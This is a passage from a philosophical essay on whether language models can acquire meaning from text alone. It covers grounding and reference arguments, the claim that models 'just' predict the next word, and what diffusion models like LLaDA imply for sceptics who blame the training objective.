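Bender and Koller also apply their argument to programming languages. They claim that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could not learn to run a program, because the code doesn't show what programs output. One reply is that code often contains tests, such as a line asserting that `x` equals 3 right after the program sets it to 3. Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so a model could learn from them.

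Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, ask how far this could go. Their learner can choose any two expressions and any context, and is always told correctly whether the two have the same value there. These answers are enough to represent each expression's value if that value doesn't change with context, as in plain arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the expression, and uses that string's position to represent the value. "2+6" and "8" then get the same number.

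The method fails when values depend on context. Suppose a function returns whether a number $n$ is less than a secret number $M$, which may be infinite. A learner that has asked about every $n$ up to 1,000 and got "true" each time can't tell whether $M$ is 1,001 or infinite. The same problem arises for any finite set of questions, because $M$ could be finite but larger than every number the learner has asked about.

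This limit holds for every algorithm, so no pretraining objective could avoid it. It less clearly supports Bender and Koller. A person who could run the function but not look up $M$ would also be stuck after 1,000 tests, even though running programs is what the octopus was supposed to be unable to do. The theorem seems to be about learning from finite evidence in general, and grounding helps only if it reveals $M$ directly. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

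### Conceptual roles and grounding

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject premise 1. Many meaningful expressions refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine". Even "postage stamp" gets its meaning from how the concept relates to others, such as payment, letters and delivery, which philosophers call its conceptual role. The stamps we have seen don't determine that meaning, since we can imagine stamps made of clear glass or stamps that exist only online. Text contains clues to conceptual roles because people with those concepts wrote it, much as the moon's movements contain clues to gravity.

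Piantadosi and Hill conclude that what a model means can be determined only from how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture, training data or objective. The objective can still matter indirectly by changing those relations. For example, next-token models that can name a piece of music when given its composer often can't name the composer when given the piece, so their concepts of both are arguably incomplete. The effect of the objective is therefore a matter of degree, which experiments can measure. There is also still much to dispute about reference, which Piantadosi and Hill treat as one optional part of a concept's role.

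Coelho Mollo and Millière treat reference as central but argue that language models can have it. In their view, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so. The link can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. A language model gets its information in a similar way.

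The selection requirement is harder to meet. Predicting the next token correctly is success within language, so it may not give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond mainly by appealing to fine-tuning. When developers reward a model for true answers, its success depends on facts about the world, and internal states persist because they help the model get those facts right. Developers can fine-tune a diffusion model in the same way, so this argument doesn't depend on the pretraining objective. In a later Brains Blog post, they add more tentatively that text prediction may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning. For example, a model that predicts moves in a board game may come to represent the board because doing so improves its predictions. The same should be true whether the model predicts masked moves or next moves.

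The argument is weaker for a JEPA before any further training. Its loss rewards agreement with its own target encoder, and the safeguards against collapse make the vectors vary but don't by themselves require them to be accurate about the world. The argument is stronger when the model has to plan, because success then depends on what happens in the world, such as whether a robot arm picks up a cup. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related point about data, which is that a model that takes pixels as input may still represent only patterns of pixels unless its training has selected for representing more than that.

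In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) describes grounding as something organisms achieve through encounters with a world that matters to them. If so, neither video nor any objective in this comparison could supply it.

Sahlgren and Carlsson think that much of the dispute comes from treating understanding as a single thing. Suppose someone carrying a heavy box towards a door calls out "door!" A person who replies "yes, it is" knows what the word refers to but has missed what the speaker wants. Someone else might use the word perfectly in an essay but be unable to open a door. Sahlgren and Carlsson hold that language models acquire structural understanding, which covers how expressions combine and substitute for one another, and that training on images or sound as well would extend this understanding to those forms of data. The training data again limits this understanding in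 both masked and next-token models.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Some objections are about the objective itself, such as Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that next-token training teaches models to plan badly. Researchers can test that claim by changing the training. The claim that a language model *just* predicts the next word is much harder to test. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on the need for nuance in these debates, attributes a version of it to Murray Shanahan. On his account, when we ask a model for the capital of the Netherlands, we are actually asking which word is likely to come next, given the statistics of its training text.

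Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, distinguish the claim that LLMs are just next-token predictors from the claim that they are "stochastic parrots", which produce text without knowing what it means. Parrots don't predict words, and something that predicts words might, in principle, know what they mean. The paper sets aside the question of meaning and offers two arguments against the word "just".

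One reply is that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children started playing with it, and its makers turned it into a toy by adding colours and moulds. WD-40 is still a water displacer, although many people use it as a lubricant, because nobody redesigned it for that. Language models are like Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. This is a good reply for finished assistants, but it doesn't cover a model that has only been pretrained.

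Their other argument, about explanation, does cover such models. If we trained one model on questions about baseball and another on baking advice, the first could list pitchers from the 1970s but couldn't explain how to whisk an egg. Both predict the next token, so to explain the difference we have to mention what each has learned about its subject. Diffusion models strengthen this argument, because we could retrain both models to fill in masked tokens and the explanation would stay the same.

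The word "next" also makes the task sound narrower than it is. As *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* points out, generating a document one token at a time is statistically equivalent to generating it whole. A system's abilities depend on its tools as well as its model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, a next-token model connected to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

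### If a diffusion model does not understand either

Suppose a sceptic says that GPT-style models don't understand language *because* they learned by predicting the next token. The natural test is whether a native diffusion model with about the same abilities understands language. LLaDA and iLLaDA are examples, since they perform about as well as next-token models of their size on many tasks.

A sceptic who thinks next-token prediction keeps a model from understanding language has to decide whether a model trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens understands it. If the sceptic says no, then next-token prediction was not the reason the next-token predictor lacked understanding, since removing it made no difference. If the sceptic says yes, then hiding tokens at random, instead of always hiding the next one, has produced understanding in a model that can do no more than that predictor.

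A sceptic who answers no can reply that a model may have more than one problem, so fixing one may not produce understanding even if it was a real obstacle. Perhaps next-token prediction and masked prediction each rule out understanding. But then the sceptic needs to say what is wrong with masked prediction. If the fault is that the model learned only from text, the objection is now Bender and Koller's and no longer depends on the training objective. If the fault is that prediction is not understanding, the objection applies equally to V-JEPA and to the world models that LeCun recommends, which also learn by prediction.

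Anyone who thinks the argument depends on the objective has to explain what relevant difference the objective makes. Block diffusion turns next-token prediction into masked diffusion gradually, as the blocks get larger. Understanding need not begin at an exact block size, but something relevant to it should increase as the blocks grow. The most promising candidates are specific abilities, such as recalling a fact in either direction. A sceptic could reasonably say that understanding a fact includes this ability, in which case LLaDA understands some facts better than Qwen2.5 does. But this difference in degree gives no reason to think that next-token models lack understanding altogether, especially since training them on reversed text fixes much of the problem.

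The sceptic can also deny that diffusion models and next-token models have equal abilities. No native diffusion model is known to match the best next-token models, so the dilemma applies only to abilities that both kinds have. But this defence is awkward for a sceptic who thinks next-token prediction is the obstacle, because only next-token models have clearly shown the remaining abilities.

The best reply is that understanding depends on how a system produces its answers. Bender and Koller cite John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules from books. If that person doesn't understand, equal performance doesn't guarantee equal understanding, and a diffusion model might understand where a next-token model only appears to. The evidence would then have to come from inside the models, and the objective would be at most a clue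 to what is there. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 do differ internally. LLaDA depends less on its early layers, for example, but nobody has explained why that should make it any better at understanding.
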